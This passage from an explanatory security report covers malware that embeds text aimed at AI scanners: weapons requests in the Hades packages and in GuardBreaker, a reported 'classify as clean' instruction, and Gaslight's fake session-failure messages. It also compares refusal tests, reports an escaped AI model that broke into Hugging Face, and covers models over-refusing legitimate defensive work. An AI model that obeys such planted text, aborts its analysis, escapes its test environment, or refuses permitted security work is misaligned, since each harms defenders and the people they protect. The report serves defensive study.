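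Many of the Hades packages were scientific tools. *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (Raj, 2026), an article for the security company Endor Labs, examines six that researchers, mostly in universities and biotechnology companies, use to study genes, patients' symptoms and networks of biological data. Raj warns that such researchers often share computing clusters, so the worm could spread from one infected laptop to every machine in a cluster.

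The attackers also targeted people who build AI software. *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* (Boychenko, 2026), a report for the security company Socket, lists fake packages that posed as connectors for AI tools. Other fakes had names one letter away from those of popular packages, to catch developers who mistyped them.

Some of the packages ran the malware whenever Python started, and others ran it when a program loaded the package. Either way, the malware downloaded Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, and used it to run the payload. The payload collected passwords and access keys for GitHub, package registries and cloud services, along with SSH keys and the settings of AI coding tools. It encrypted this data and uploaded it to public GitHub repositories.

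Raj found an attacker's GitHub account that began receiving stolen data within 20 minutes of the six packages' release. According to StepSecurity, a company that protects automated build systems, the malware also installs a background program that checks whether the stolen GitHub key still works. If somebody has revoked the key, the program deletes the user's files.

The number of known packages rose quickly. Socket's first count, from the weekend of 6–7 June, was 37 malicious wheels (ready-to-install Python files) across 19 packages (The Hacker News, 2026). Boychenko then added 23 uploads to the count, bringing the PyPI total to 60 uploads across 37 packages. On 9 June, SecurityWeek reported StepSecurity's separate count of at least 29 packages.

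SecurityWeek and Boychenko also give a total of 471 malicious uploads, but 411 of those were npm packages from the wider campaign. None of these figures is a count of files containing the weapons text. At least one of the 60 PyPI uploads had no payload file, and the reports don't establish whether all the packages from the first weekend contained the text.

### The comment ahead of the payload

The payload's main file begins with a long comment, followed by the obfuscated malware. Boychenko says the comment contains fake system instructions, which imitate those a developer gives a model, and material likely to break an AI company's rules. Raj adds that the comment includes a claim that the model's safety rules are suspended and requests for help with biological and nuclear weapons.

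Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* suggests that the malware author expected the model to refuse requests like these and never reach the payload. This is more plausible than a jailbreak, an attempt to make a model ignore its safety training, though such requests normally appear in jailbreaks. A malware author gains nothing from weapons instructions produced inside somebody else's scanner.

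Boychenko agrees that the comment was designed to trigger refusals, but says that in badly designed pipelines it might also confuse the model or lead the scanner to classify the file before reaching the malware. Raj doesn't mention refusals and calls the comment a decoy that fills the part of the file an AI triage tool is likely to summarise.

A decoy could work even on a model with no safety training. The file is more than five megabytes long, so a scanner might well send the model only part of it. If that part contained little besides the comment, the model could give a full answer that omitted the payload. Checking for refusals wouldn't reveal this failure, but the scanner could avoid it by recording how much of the file the model had received.

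The malware also abuses AI tools in ways unrelated to refusals. StepSecurity found that it changes the configuration files of 14 AI coding tools and similar systems so that it runs again when a developer opens an infected project. Raj found that it sends requests to an Anthropic web address. Those requests fail, but they look like ordinary traffic from a company that uses Claude. Zscaler notes that the attackers hadn't compromised Anthropic's systems.

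The attackers also did not depend on the comment to avoid detection. According to Raj, the malware checks for common security products and, where it can, shuts down StepSecurity's monitoring tool before stealing anything.

### Refusal or a clean verdict

StepSecurity instead describes the planted text as instructions for a model to ignore the obfuscated code, classify the package as clean and write a reassuring report. That would make it an attempt at verdict steering, like the passage in Skynet. StepSecurity shows the text in a screenshot, but its written description doesn't mention weapons.

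Zscaler lists two ways the text could defeat a scanner: a false clean verdict, which it marks as "observed" in the payload file, and a safety refusal. However, Zscaler takes its description of the text from StepSecurity and reports no test in which a scanner returned a clean verdict. StepSecurity observed only an instruction in a file. Zscaler's article therefore doesn't independently confirm StepSecurity's reading or show that the instruction worked.

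The Hacker News also describes the text as an instruction to call the package safe, in a passage about the packages StepSecurity had analysed. Schneier and Tom's Hardware relied on Socket. The disagreement is between three companies that analysed the malware themselves. Socket and Endor Labs found content likely to cause a refusal, while StepSecurity found an instruction to approve the package.

One explanation is that the companies had different files. StepSecurity and Raj disagree about which file launches the malware in version 0.8.101 of ensmallen, a package for machine learning on graphs. StepSecurity found the launch code in one of the package's readable Python files, but Raj reports that this file was unchanged and that the launcher was inside a compiled component. Their descriptions of the encryption and the version of Bun also differ.

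Zscaler lists two hashes, which are fingerprints for exact copies of a file, for the payload file. At least two versions therefore existed, but their comments may still have been the same. Datadog Security Labs found that the worm's released source code encodes its text differently in each build, so two builds with identical comments would have different hashes.

Alternatively, a single comment may have contained both kinds of text. Raj reproduces only part of the comment, and the omitted part could include an instruction to approve the package. StepSecurity may have described that instruction and left out the weapons text, perhaps because it seemed irrelevant or because the company didn't want to repeat it.

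The written accounts don't show which explanation is right, but someone with both payload files could find out by comparing the two comments. For now, the weapons text is better established than the instruction to approve the package. Raj quotes some of the weapons text and Boychenko independently describes similar content, while only StepSecurity reports the instruction.

A scanner that ignores instructions in a file might pass a defender's test based on StepSecurity's description and still fail to analyze the malware because the weapons text triggers a guardrail.

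### How defenders caught the packages

Endor Labs noticed the six scientific packages partly because of how they were uploaded. Python developers normally publish with standard Python tools, but the attackers used Bun. All six packages appeared in under a minute, and none had a matching release in its project's GitHub repository. The comment couldn't hide these signs because they came from the circumstances of the upload.

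Endor Labs reported the packages to PyPI, which quarantined all six within 30 minutes. The times in Raj's article suggest that the fastest quarantine took about three minutes and the slowest 23. Anyone who installed a package before it was quarantined could still have lost credentials.

The comment didn't protect the file from conventional scanning either. Boychenko writes that it is "not a magical bypass against static detection". Tools can still search for known patterns, measure how random the contents look, or analyse the structure of the code. They can also decode the payload or watch what it does when it runs.

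A code style checker stopped a related attack. The Hacker News reports that someone took over a GitHub account and tried twice to add a Shai-Hulud variant to gpt-pilot, an AI programming tool. Both attempts failed because the malicious code broke the project's formatting rules, which a program called Ruff checked automatically.

AI scanners may also have helped. According to a summary of Socket's first report, published on the website Plushcap, Socket's AI malware detection system found the first wave. This would be good evidence that the comment failed against at least one AI scanner, but only if the packages from that weekend contained the comment.

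Boychenko also presents a successful analysis by Socket's AI scanner of a package posing as part of LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications. The analysis describes how the package started Bun and searched the computer for a payload to run. This package was the upload without a payload file, and the comment Boychenko describes was in the payload. The analysis therefore doesn't show that the scanner had got past the planted text, which a reader of Schneier's blog had wondered about.

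No public source gives the number of scanners that the comment stopped. Tom's Hardware mentions one person who asked Anthropic's Fable to examine the file and had the chat paused, but calls this "by no means scientific". That test shows that the file could interrupt one consumer application once. A security company's scanner may use a different model, a different request or a looser filter. Cohen's test of several models is better evidence about the models, but not about the scanners companies were using in June.

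Security companies could estimate the number of failures by checking how their systems handled the known Hades files. Some failures would be hard to find, because a scanner that treats a missing answer as a clean result may not have recorded the refusal.

### Who was behind it

Raj attributes Hades to TeamPCP, the group thought to have written Shai-Hulud. Cloudsmith's *The evolution of Shai-Hulud-style worms* also attributes the Shai-Hulud, Miasma and Hades waves to the group. Zscaler links the earlier waves to TeamPCP with high confidence but considers attribution less certain after 12 May, when the worm's source code appeared on GitHub.

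Whoever released the worm's code seems to have wanted others to copy it. According to Zscaler, the code came with a licence that lets anyone reuse it, and a post on a criminal forum offered $1,000 in cryptocurrency for the largest supply-chain attack built with it. Datadog Security Labs found instructions to change the encryption keys and the servers that receive stolen data. SecurityWeek reports that the first clones appeared soon afterwards.

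Investigators often link attacks by finding the same unusual code or methods in each. The release made this kind of evidence much weaker for Shai-Hulud. Datadog Security Labs checked the code for 22 techniques that earlier reports had attributed to TeamPCP and found 19. Anyone who built the program would reproduce those techniques, whether or not they belonged to the group.

The Hades malware stops if the computer's language is set to Russian, a detail Raj associates with TeamPCP. But the released code contains the same check, so someone else could have copied it. The encryption keys don't help much to identify the attacker either. StepSecurity describes a 2,048-bit public key in Hades, while the released code has a 4,096-bit one, so somebody had replaced it. TeamPCP could have done that as easily as a newcomer following the instructions.

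Hades also used a file that makes Python run the malware every time Python starts, a method Datadog Security Labs didn't find in the released code. A March attack that Zscaler attributes to TeamPCP had used the same method. This is slight evidence that the original group wrote Hades, but another author could have copied the method from earlier public reports of the March attack.

The comment doesn't identify its author. Zscaler includes prompt injection against AI scanners among the techniques that the May release made public, but its timeline first lists the technique in the Hades packages of 8 June. Datadog Security Labs' analysis of the released code doesn't mention such a comment. Whoever prepared Hades may therefore have added it, and that could have been TeamPCP or someone else using its code.

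Later attacks kept reusing the worm. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* describes another variant in August. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that a payload that researchers had already documented reappeared in four npm releases in September. In November, *Shai-Hulud Descendant Surfaces in Malicious Ruby Gem* (Pandya, 2026) described a descendant in a package for the Ruby programming language.

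Anyone who reuses the Hades payload unchanged also copies the comment containing the weapons text. Finding that text in a later package therefore wouldn't show that the package's distributor chose to target AI scanners, or even knew the text was there.

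## Tests of whether planted text stops a model

Two tests from the first half of 2026 gave opposite results on whether weapons text like that in the Shai-Hulud packages makes a model refuse. In JFrog's test, Claude delivered no analysis of a file containing such text, however the tester submitted it. In the other test, weapons text had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6. Both tests were small, and they differed in too many ways to show why their results conflicted.

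### One malicious file, several models

Cohen published JFrog's test on 15 June 2026. The test file came from an infected npm package in the Shai-Hulud campaign and contained both real malware and the planted text. Cohen gave it to models through chat websites, through APIs (interfaces that let other software send requests to a model), inside Claude Code, and on a local computer with Ollama, a program for running downloadable models.

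Guardrails blocked Claude's answer through every access route tested. They also blocked Gemini's answer through the API, but in the chat app Gemini identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen, one of Alibaba's open models, read the whole file and pointed out both the planted text and the payload.

Cohen concludes that the results depended on whether a guardrail stood in front of the analysis, not on how capable the model was. Gemini's results support this, because a model that could read the file in the chat app could presumably read it through the API too. But Google may run different versions of Gemini in the app and the API, and Cohen doesn't name any versions. The conclusion is also partly circular, since the main sign of a guardrail was that it blocked the answer. A setup that answered may have had a guardrail that didn't react to this file.

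Cohen's observations of the blocked answers are stronger evidence. Before the guardrail deleted them, the answers mentioned both the planted text and the suspicious code, so the text had not misled the model, and the model had not refused the task. The trigger for the guardrail, Anthropic's filter, is less clear. It could have been the planted text, the malware, or the model's description of them.

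Giving the models the same file without the planted text would have helped to settle this, but Cohen doesn't report doing so. Anthropic's filters sometimes interrupt Claude during ordinary malware analysis, so they might have blocked this file even without the planted text.

Cohen also doesn't say how many times each set-up received the file, so a model that answered once might have refused on the next attempt. The article warns that the results reflect the settings of particular apps and APIs at the time and will change as companies adjust their guardrails. The test is good evidence that a guardrail can block a correct analysis of real malware, but it doesn't show how often this happens or reliably show which services would block the file today.

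### Weapons text in a harmless program

*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) describes 220 test runs between 22 March and 5 April 2026, nearly all on Claude Opus 4.6. Most were about whether misleading names in obfuscated code survive when the model rewrites the code to be readable, but some concerned refusals.

In seven tests, a harmless program contained irrelevant text, including false comments, legal threats and material about weapons. Each time, the model dismissed the text as prompt injection or dead code (code that never runs) and continued the analysis.

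These seven tests were exploratory. Guzmán Lorenzo ran them in Claude Code, apparently once per file, and the study's index lists only two files that contained weapons text. Two failures are weak evidence that a trigger doesn't work. Fetterman gives a 35% success rate for the best techniques in Talos's tests. At that rate, weapons text would fail twice in a row about 42% of the time (0.65 × 0.65).

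Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, did refuse a file of readable code that resembled malware. Guzmán Lorenzo sent it to each model three times through the API, and both refused every time. The refusals are unlikely to be a fluke for this file, but they are weak evidence of how the models would treat other files.

The wording of the request also mattered. When Guzmán Lorenzo simply asked Opus 4.6 to deobfuscate a harmless file, it did not refuse in any of five runs. It refused in one of five when the request gave a practical reason, and in all five when the request described the job as security work. If the wording made no difference, a split of five refusals against none would happen less than 1% of the time.

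This could be important for malware scanners, because their requests are always about security. But the study counted refusals with a program that searched the answers for words and phrases including "malware", "compromised" and "do not run", which a model might use when correctly warning about a suspicious file. A request about security would also make such words more likely. Guzmán Lorenzo checked ten answers by hand, from four groups of tests that included the security wording, and agreed with the program every time. That is reassuring, but most of the answers remain unchecked. The API responses are public, so other researchers could review the rest.

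### What could explain the difference

Both testers used Claude Code and got opposite results, so how the model received the file can't be the whole explanation, though it may have some effect. Guzmán Lorenzo tried another file with malware-like code, which the model analyzed in a single Claude Code run but refused to analyze in all five API runs. In Claude Code the model could use tools, and in some sessions a person sent follow-up messages, while the API runs had neither. The single success could also have been luck.

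A more promising explanation is that weapons text affects the guardrail but not the model. Opus 4.6 identified the text as irrelevant in April, and the models Cohen watched in June did the same before the guardrail intervened. On this explanation, the models behaved alike in both tests and only the guardrails differed. The refusals of malware-like code that Guzmán Lorenzo reported would then have a different cause. They probably came from the model itself, since the program detected them from the wording of the answers.

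*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) offers some support from biology requests. It tested 19 models on 141 research prompts about protein design in May 2026. Anthropic's models were much more likely to refuse than other companies' models, and 99.8% of their refusals were categorized under safety policy. The researchers attribute this to the service they used to access the models, not to the models' own reasoning.

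They also varied the standing instruction given to five of the models. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others. A filter that reacts to subject matter would keep refusal rates stable, as they were for Anthropic's models. In Guzmán Lorenzo's test, however, Opus 4.6 went from never refusing to always refusing when the request changed, which looks more like refusal by the model itself. The comparison is only suggestive, because one study concerned proteins and the other code.

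*RefusalBench* also makes it less likely that Opus 4.6 had no filter. Weidener and colleagues sent it 15 clearly harmful biology requests, five times each, and filtering by Anthropic's service produced a refusal all 75 times. However, this was a month after Guzmán Lorenzo's tests, and the requests came directly from the user. Nobody has shown whether the same filter covered Claude Code in April, or how it treated weapons text inside a program.

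Training alone can apparently produce some refusals too. In *Acoda* (Rao, Dong and colleagues, 2026), two small open models each refused in some, but fewer than half, of 30 answers.

The files may also explain the difference. Cohen's contained malware, while Guzmán Lorenzo's weapons text was in a harmless program. A filter that weighs the whole exchange might allow a passage about weapons in a harmless program but block the same passage beside code that steals passwords. Or the malware alone might have been enough to trigger the filter. Neither tester separated these possibilities, and their planted texts also differed.

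Cohen doesn't say which version of Claude received the file. A version newer than Opus 4.6 may have had a stricter filter. Anthropic could also have changed the settings for existing models between April and June. This will be difficult to test now because outsiders can't restore the old settings.

The wording of the request might also account for some of the blocking, if Cohen asked for a malware analysis and Guzmán Lorenzo asked only what the code did. Cohen describes what a scanner typically asks a model but doesn't give the wording used in the test. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), which draws on 2,390 prompts from a cyber defence competition, reports that security language can raise refusals even without a suspicious file.

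### What a sound test would need

Researchers could separate several of these explanations by giving the same model four versions of each file with the same request. The versions would be malware with and without the planted text, and harmless code with and without it. If the model refused only the versions with planted text, the text would be causing the refusals. If it refused both malware versions, the text would not be necessary for a refusal. Repeating the comparison through another route or with another request would show whether those matter too.

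The test would need many files. If a model refused none of 20 malicious files containing planted text, its true refusal rate could still plausibly be as high as about 14%. To show with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 different files with no refusals. Running one file 300 times would not be enough, because a guardrail might always react to some files and never to others.

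*MARS* (Choi, 2026) comes closest to this design, although its planted text resembled instructions and wasn't meant to cause refusals. MARS extracts information from a program and gives it to a language model, which either labels the program directly or lists claims about the program's behaviour. A fixed set of rules then turns those claims into a verdict. Choi tested both methods with three models on 182 files, half of them malicious, and gave the models the malicious files both with and without the planted text.

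Choi found no clear effect overall. When the text was present, the models flagged 3 percentage points more of the malicious files with direct labels and 1.5 points fewer with the list of claims. Both differences could be due to chance. But the list of claims affected one model much more than the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 28 of the 44 malicious files it had flagged without the text, while Gemma4-31B missed 5 of 75 and GLM-5.2 missed none of 64.

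Some of those 28 losses may have been random. In a separate experiment with nothing planted, Choi ran a smaller set of files ten times each. Using the list of claims, Gemini 2.5 Flash was consistent across all ten runs on whether to raise an alert for only 20 of 30 Windows programs, compared with 26 of 29 Linux programs. One run with the planted text and one without it can easily differ for reasons unrelated to the text, so a sound test has to repeat both.

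The experiment also gives indirect evidence about refusals. Choi's software required answers in a fixed format, and only 12 of 4,368 responses failed to fit it. Refusals written as ordinary sentences would presumably have failed, so they can't have been common. This provides a baseline for these three models, but text written to trigger a guardrail could have a very different effect.

A report of the results should name the exact model version, because the names Choi used could refer to different versions as the companies updated the models behind them. The provider also withdrew two other models during the project, so nobody can repeat the runs with those models through the same service.

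Results can depend on a model's settings as well as its version. Cisco Talos' *Choose your fighter* compares 66 combinations of model and reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. The models examined computer logs that contained no planted text. Safeguards and refusals stopped none of Claude Sonnet 5's attempts at low or medium effort, but they stopped four at the second-highest setting and five at the highest. A company that tested Sonnet 5 at low effort and then used it at the highest could get refusals that did not occur in its test.

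The harmless files in a test should resemble the malicious ones in every other respect. On the Windows programs in Choi's full collection, a conventional classifier using only simple features, such as a file's size, its processor type and how random its contents looked, reached 93.6% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on malicious and harmless files). A model could therefore do well on such a collection without understanding any code. For the tests of planted text, Choi used a subset with equal numbers of malicious and harmless files for each processor type.

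Harmless files that contain weapons text would also show how many false alarms a scanner raises by holding every file with such text. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), a safety ranking of AI models published on 1 December, similarly combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless requests on the same subjects, so a model can't get the top score by refusing everything.

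Artificial Analysis tests companies' closed models through their own services but runs open models locally without guardrails, so only the closed models' scores reflect whatever filters their makers use. This is a reasonable way to imitate a determined user, but a company choosing a scanner would need to test an open model with the guardrail it plans to add. The ranking also covers requests that harm people directly, not harmful-looking text inside a file. Cohen, Guzmán Lorenzo and Choi tested planted text, but on models released before September 2026.

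Weidener and colleagues counted refusals of their plainly harmful requests with a program that looked for refusal phrases near the start of each answer and treated empty or filtered responses as refusals. On a sample of 150 responses, its labels matched those of a panel of three other models 97.3% of the time. A malware test should record filtered responses separately from refusals the model wrote, because a company might fix filtering by changing its access to the service and refusals by rewording its request.

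Finally, researchers should test the whole pipeline as well as the model. Eleven malicious files in Choi's collection got no verdict from any of the six models in the main comparison because the extraction software had produced too much text, as much as 25 megabytes for one file. Choi had to count these files as missed malware, although no model refused them and nobody had planted anything in them. Researchers who gave each model only a short, clean excerpt would not have found this fault.

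A test of the model alone also wouldn't show whether the pipeline allows or blocks a file after the model refuses to analyze it. Researchers should record whether each malicious file reached a user, and how much time and money its analysis took. Cisco Talos counted costs this way in its log experiment, dividing the price of all attempts, including failed ones, by the number of usable results.

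## Two state-linked cases: macOS.Gaslight and GuardBreaker

In the summer of 2026, two security companies reported planted text in malware that they linked to governments. SentinelOne's research group described macOS.Gaslight, a Mac program that it attributes to activity aligned with North Korea. The program contains text suggesting to an AI model that the model's analysis session is breaking down. ESET described GuardBreaker, its name for a decoy request for help with a nuclear weapon. The request appears in a script used by UAC-0099, a hacking group that ESET considers aligned with Russia. Neither company reports testing its sample on an AI system.

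### False reports of a failing session

Someone uploaded the Gaslight file to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026. SentinelLABS came across it in early June, after Apple added it to XProtect, the malware scanner built into macOS. The program is a backdoor, which gives an outsider continuing access to a computer. Its operator sends it commands through Telegram. It can collect browser data, lists of installed programs, the history of typed commands and a copy of the keychain where macOS stores passwords.

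The file also contains 38 false system messages, totaling about 3.5 kilobytes. Most describe technical problems, such as expired credentials, a lack of memory or disk space, and operations that keep failing. Others are bogus warnings about security flaws.

These messages make most sense as an attack on an AI agent that examines a file in many steps. The software that runs such an agent sends it both material from the file and status reports, such as a notice that a decompiler has crashed. Gaslight's block imitates the format of this software's text, so a model might mistake part of the file for a status report about its own session. An agent that really had run out of memory would reasonably stop or submit unfinished work. SentinelLABS concludes that the author wanted the agent to abort, shorten or refuse the analysis.

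Gaslight's messages contain little that a guardrail screening for weapons content would detect. They depend on the model believing them, as FRUITSHELL's false comment does, so treating a file's contents only as evidence should help against Gaslight, as it should against verdict steering. Unlike FRUITSHELL's comment, the messages are meant to keep the analyst from getting a complete answer rather than to produce a wrong one.

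The bogus security warnings come closest to the subjects that safety training covers. According to TechRadar's *This macOS malware can avoid AI analysis with gaslighting prompts*, some of the messages describe static analysis as unsafe. A model that believed this might refuse to continue out of caution. A model that stopped because it thought the disk was full would instead report a technical fault, and a pipeline that looked only for refusals could miss the interruption.

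Ordinary software can check most of these claims because they concern the analyst's own system. The program running the agent can check whether the credentials have expired or the disk is full without relying on the model. A shortened analysis is harder to detect because the agent may present it as finished.

Other attackers have tried to cause a real failure. ESET mentions an npm package whose main file repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently so that a model would hit its input limit before reaching the malicious script. Gaslight's block is far too short to do that.

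The messages might be less effective against a tool like Code Insight, which makes a single request for each Apple file and so has no long session to interrupt. SentinelLABS stresses that Gaslight has 38 messages while earlier malware used a single planted passage, but nobody has published a comparison showing that the larger number works better.

### A weapons request in a phishing script

ESET announced GuardBreaker in posts on X, and Markovic (2026) reported it on 31 August in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*. The decoy request was in a comment in a file written in VBScript, an old Windows scripting language. UAC-0099 used the script in the early stages of an attack on a Ukrainian target that ESET doesn't name. ESET believes the group wanted an AI scanner's guardrails to stop the inspection before it reached the malicious code.

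The script was meant to download and install MATCHBOIL, a loader, or small program that fetches further malware. According to ESET's *MATCHBOIL* (2026), the victim usually gets an email with a link to an archive and has to be tricked into opening the script inside it. MATCHBOIL then contacts the group's server and installs whatever the server sends. *What is MATCHBOIL?* (Zorz, 2026) quotes an ESET researcher who has seen the loader install MATCHWOK, a backdoor that can take screenshots and run PowerShell commands.

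The script therefore comes near the start of the attack, and an email scanner that failed open on it could let the rest of the malware follow.

Markovic links the script to a malware chain that CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency response team, documented in July. According to The Hacker News (2026), the script in that campaign posed as a PDF document. It showed the victim a real PDF while downloading a copy of the text editor Notepad++ with a malicious plugin, which led to a new version of MATCHBOIL. The July coverage doesn't mention a weapons request. UAC-0099 may have added the comment later or used it in only some copies.

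GuardBreaker is in the same category as the weapons text in the Hades packages, and its likely effect is uncertain because the tests in the previous section conflict. ESET says models are known to decline requests like this one. That is true when a user makes the request, but models may not respond the same way to a comment in someone else's script.

### How firm the state links are

SentinelLABS has high confidence that Gaslight belongs to a cluster of North Korea-aligned Mac malware, but the evidence it gives is fairly thin. Apple's name for the detection rule places Gaslight in the BONZAI family, which SentinelLABS associates with North Korea. A related BONZAI sample also matches a rule from a second family that SentinelLABS links to North Korea.

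Apple's rule for Gaslight matches only one file, by its hash, so a match doesn't show that Gaslight shares any code with other North Korean malware. The attribution depends on Apple's reasons for choosing the name and on SentinelLABS's reasons for linking the family to North Korea, and the article explains neither. SentinelLABS may well have stronger evidence that it hasn't published, but other researchers can't check its "high confidence" from the article alone.

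In the GuardBreaker case, the link between the script and the group is firm because ESET knows of no one else who uses MATCHBOIL. ESET links the group to Russia with only medium confidence, based on the group's choice of targets, all of them in Ukraine.

UAC-0099's dealings with Sandworm, a group known for destructive attacks in Ukraine, strengthen the case. Markovic describes Sandworm as linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. ESET says UAC-0099 can act as an initial access broker for Sandworm, breaking into networks and passing the access on. *Russia-Linked Hackers Used New Mesh Network Backdoor in Destructive Ukraine Attack* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Sandworm wiped the systems of a Ukrainian logistics company in September 2025 after UAC-0099 had gained access. In the conference talk *Inside a Sandworm Attack*, ESET researcher Cherepanov (2026) says this kind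 of collaboration is rarely documented.

A broker could work with a government's hackers without belonging to the government, so Markovic's phrase "Russian state hackers" goes further than ESET's assessment. Even if both attributions are right, they don't show who decided to plant the text. A single developer could have added it without being ordered to.

Gaslight was on VirusTotal two weeks before researchers found the first Hades packages, so its author can't have got the idea from reports about Hades. UAC-0099 could have, since almost three months passed between the two disclosures. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) presents Hades as a precedent. The similar subject matter makes copying plausible, but nuclear weapons are such an obvious forbidden topic that two authors could easily have chosen them independently.

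Gaslight is also weaker evidence of use in an operation than GuardBreaker, which ESET reports was used in an attack. SentinelLABS names no victim of Gaslight, and the file lacks the settings its operator would supply when starting it. Someone may have used it in an attack before it reached VirusTotal, or its author may still have been developing it. The two cases show that at least one state-aligned group has used a refusal trigger against a target and that another probably built malware with similar text. They don't show that this is common among such groups.

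### Planted text beside older methods

Gaslight does little to obstruct conventional analysis of its code. It looks up the system functions it needs at run time, so the list of functions in the file reveals less. Its author put more work into hiding its communications. The program encrypts what it sends and rejects connections that ordinary network inspection equipment has intercepted. It also removes the password for its Telegram account from its error messages, so an investigator can't recover it from a log.

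The missing settings may also protect the program from sandbox analysis. It can't receive commands without the Telegram password, so running the file by itself in a sandbox would presumably reveal little of what it can do. Analysts would then rely more on static analysis, and the planted messages target the AI tools that help with it.

UAC-0099 uses a much wider range of conventional methods. ESET notes that in other recent attacks the group checked for IDA and Wireshark, which records network traffic. *CERT-UA warns of UAC-0099 phishing attacks targeting Ukraine's defense sector* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the MATCHWOK backdoor stops or avoids running if it finds either tool. CERT-UA's *"Court Summons" Phishing Lure Used in Cyberattacks on Ukrainian Government* (2025) lists slightly different tools but describes the same behaviour.

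MATCHBOIL itself has become harder to analyse since its earliest known versions, from April 2024. Its developers replaced their own method of disguising the code with a commercial obfuscator. By late 2025 the loader also checked whether the computer had been running for only a short time, which can indicate a sandbox, and a version from April 2026 checked for another sign, a recent Windows installation.

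The July campaign added a loader that uses up the computer's memory and processing power if it is started without the expected arguments (settings given at launch). Paganini (2026), in *UAC-0099 Is Now Hiding Malware Inside a Fake Notepad++ Plugin*, interprets this as a way to hinder sandboxes, which often start programs without arguments.

The weapons request is aimed at language models, which read the script without running it and so never trigger the checks for a sandbox or for Wireshark. If the request fails, the sandbox checks in MATCHBOIL still work. The group risks only that the comment will draw attention to the script.

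This background also makes the motive clearer than in Skynet's case, where the author may have been experimenting or making a joke. UAC-0099 has spent two years making its malware harder to examine, so the comment was very probably a serious attempt at evasion. ESET infers that the group was "accounting for an AI system in the target's defenses". That is possible, but the group may have been thinking of security companies instead. In February 2026 someone in Ukraine uploaded two MATCHBOIL samples to VirusTotal, where AI tools and many outside researchers can examine them. The comment took almost no effort to add, so the group had reason to include it even without knowing what software a particular victim used.

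### What a person would notice

An analyst who opened the GuardBreaker script in a text editor could read the request. The victim probably wouldn't see it, because opening the file normally runs the script instead of displaying it. Gaslight is a compiled program, so an analyst would see its messages only after extracting the readable text. TechRadar says a human analyst would recognise them as fake at a glance.

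That seems right for someone who sees all 38 messages together. A single message would be less conspicuous, since ordinary programs contain many error messages about memory, disks and expired logins. An automated rule that searched for such phrases would flag a lot of legitimate software, so it would have to look for the imitation of an AI tool's layout or for an unusual number of these messages in one place. There are few innocent reasons for a short script to contain a request for help with a nuclear weapon, so a simple rule should find GuardBreaker with fewer false alarms.

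### No published test on an AI system

SentinelLABS based its findings on a static examination of Gaslight and the material embedded in it, and describes no attempt to give the file to an AI triage tool. ESET's article doesn't describe a test of GuardBreaker either. Both companies inferred the text's purpose from its content and placement, and both present the effect on a model as what the attackers intended.

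Some later accounts lost this distinction. The headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* could suggest that the evasion worked, but the article says only that the aim was to make an agent abort or refuse. OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, states that the malware causes AI tools to misinterpret or abort their analysis. An AI system wrote that summary, which offers no test to support the stronger claim.

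On 23 June, a month after Gaslight was uploaded to VirusTotal, none of the service's conventional engines that scan files without running them had flagged it. The messages are very unlikely to be the reason, because those engines don't follow sentences addressed to a language model. The file was new, and Apple's rule recognised only its hash, which gave other companies no pattern to search for.

ESET doesn't say whether the GuardBreaker attack succeeded. A successful infection would reveal little about the comment's effect unless the target had an AI scanner that refused to read the script and then let it through. The discovery of either file also doesn't prove that its planted text failed, because neither company says whether an AI tool helped find it. Public reports also omit malware that nobody has caught, which would include the cases where a trigger worked best.

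A test of Gaslight would need to run a multi-step agent with and without the false messages and compare how much of the program it examined in each case. Counting only refusals would miss an agent that stopped early but still delivered a report.

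## When models refuse genuine defenders

Models also refuse security work when no malware author has planted text to trigger a refusal, because the evidence defenders examine often contains attack commands and harmful code.

### An investigation that guardrails blocked

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 case in which an autonomous AI system broke into the company, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. The system stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. According to Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, the system was an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test.

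Hugging Face ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the attack. It first used leading commercial models, but their makers' guardrails blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Hugging Face doesn't name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

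Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours, and the company says it would usually take days. Talos writes that the switch delayed the response, which is likely, but Hugging Face doesn't say by how much. Most organisations would probably have lost more time, because few already know how to run a large model themselves.

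Cisco Talos had similar trouble in an experiment in which models judged whether a set of computer logs was real or synthetic. Talos left Anthropic's Fable out of the comparison because safeguards had blocked 21 of 31 attempts in early testing, even though Talos was using an account with the looser filters that Anthropic gives to verified security workers.

### Requests from a student competition

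*Defensive Refusal Bias*, a March 2026 study by researchers at the AI company Scale AI, covers many more requests. Its 2,390 prompts come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The students had permission for this work, so the study treats every refusal as a mistake.

The study used three models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B refused 6.6%. Together they refused 291 requests, or 12.2% of the total.

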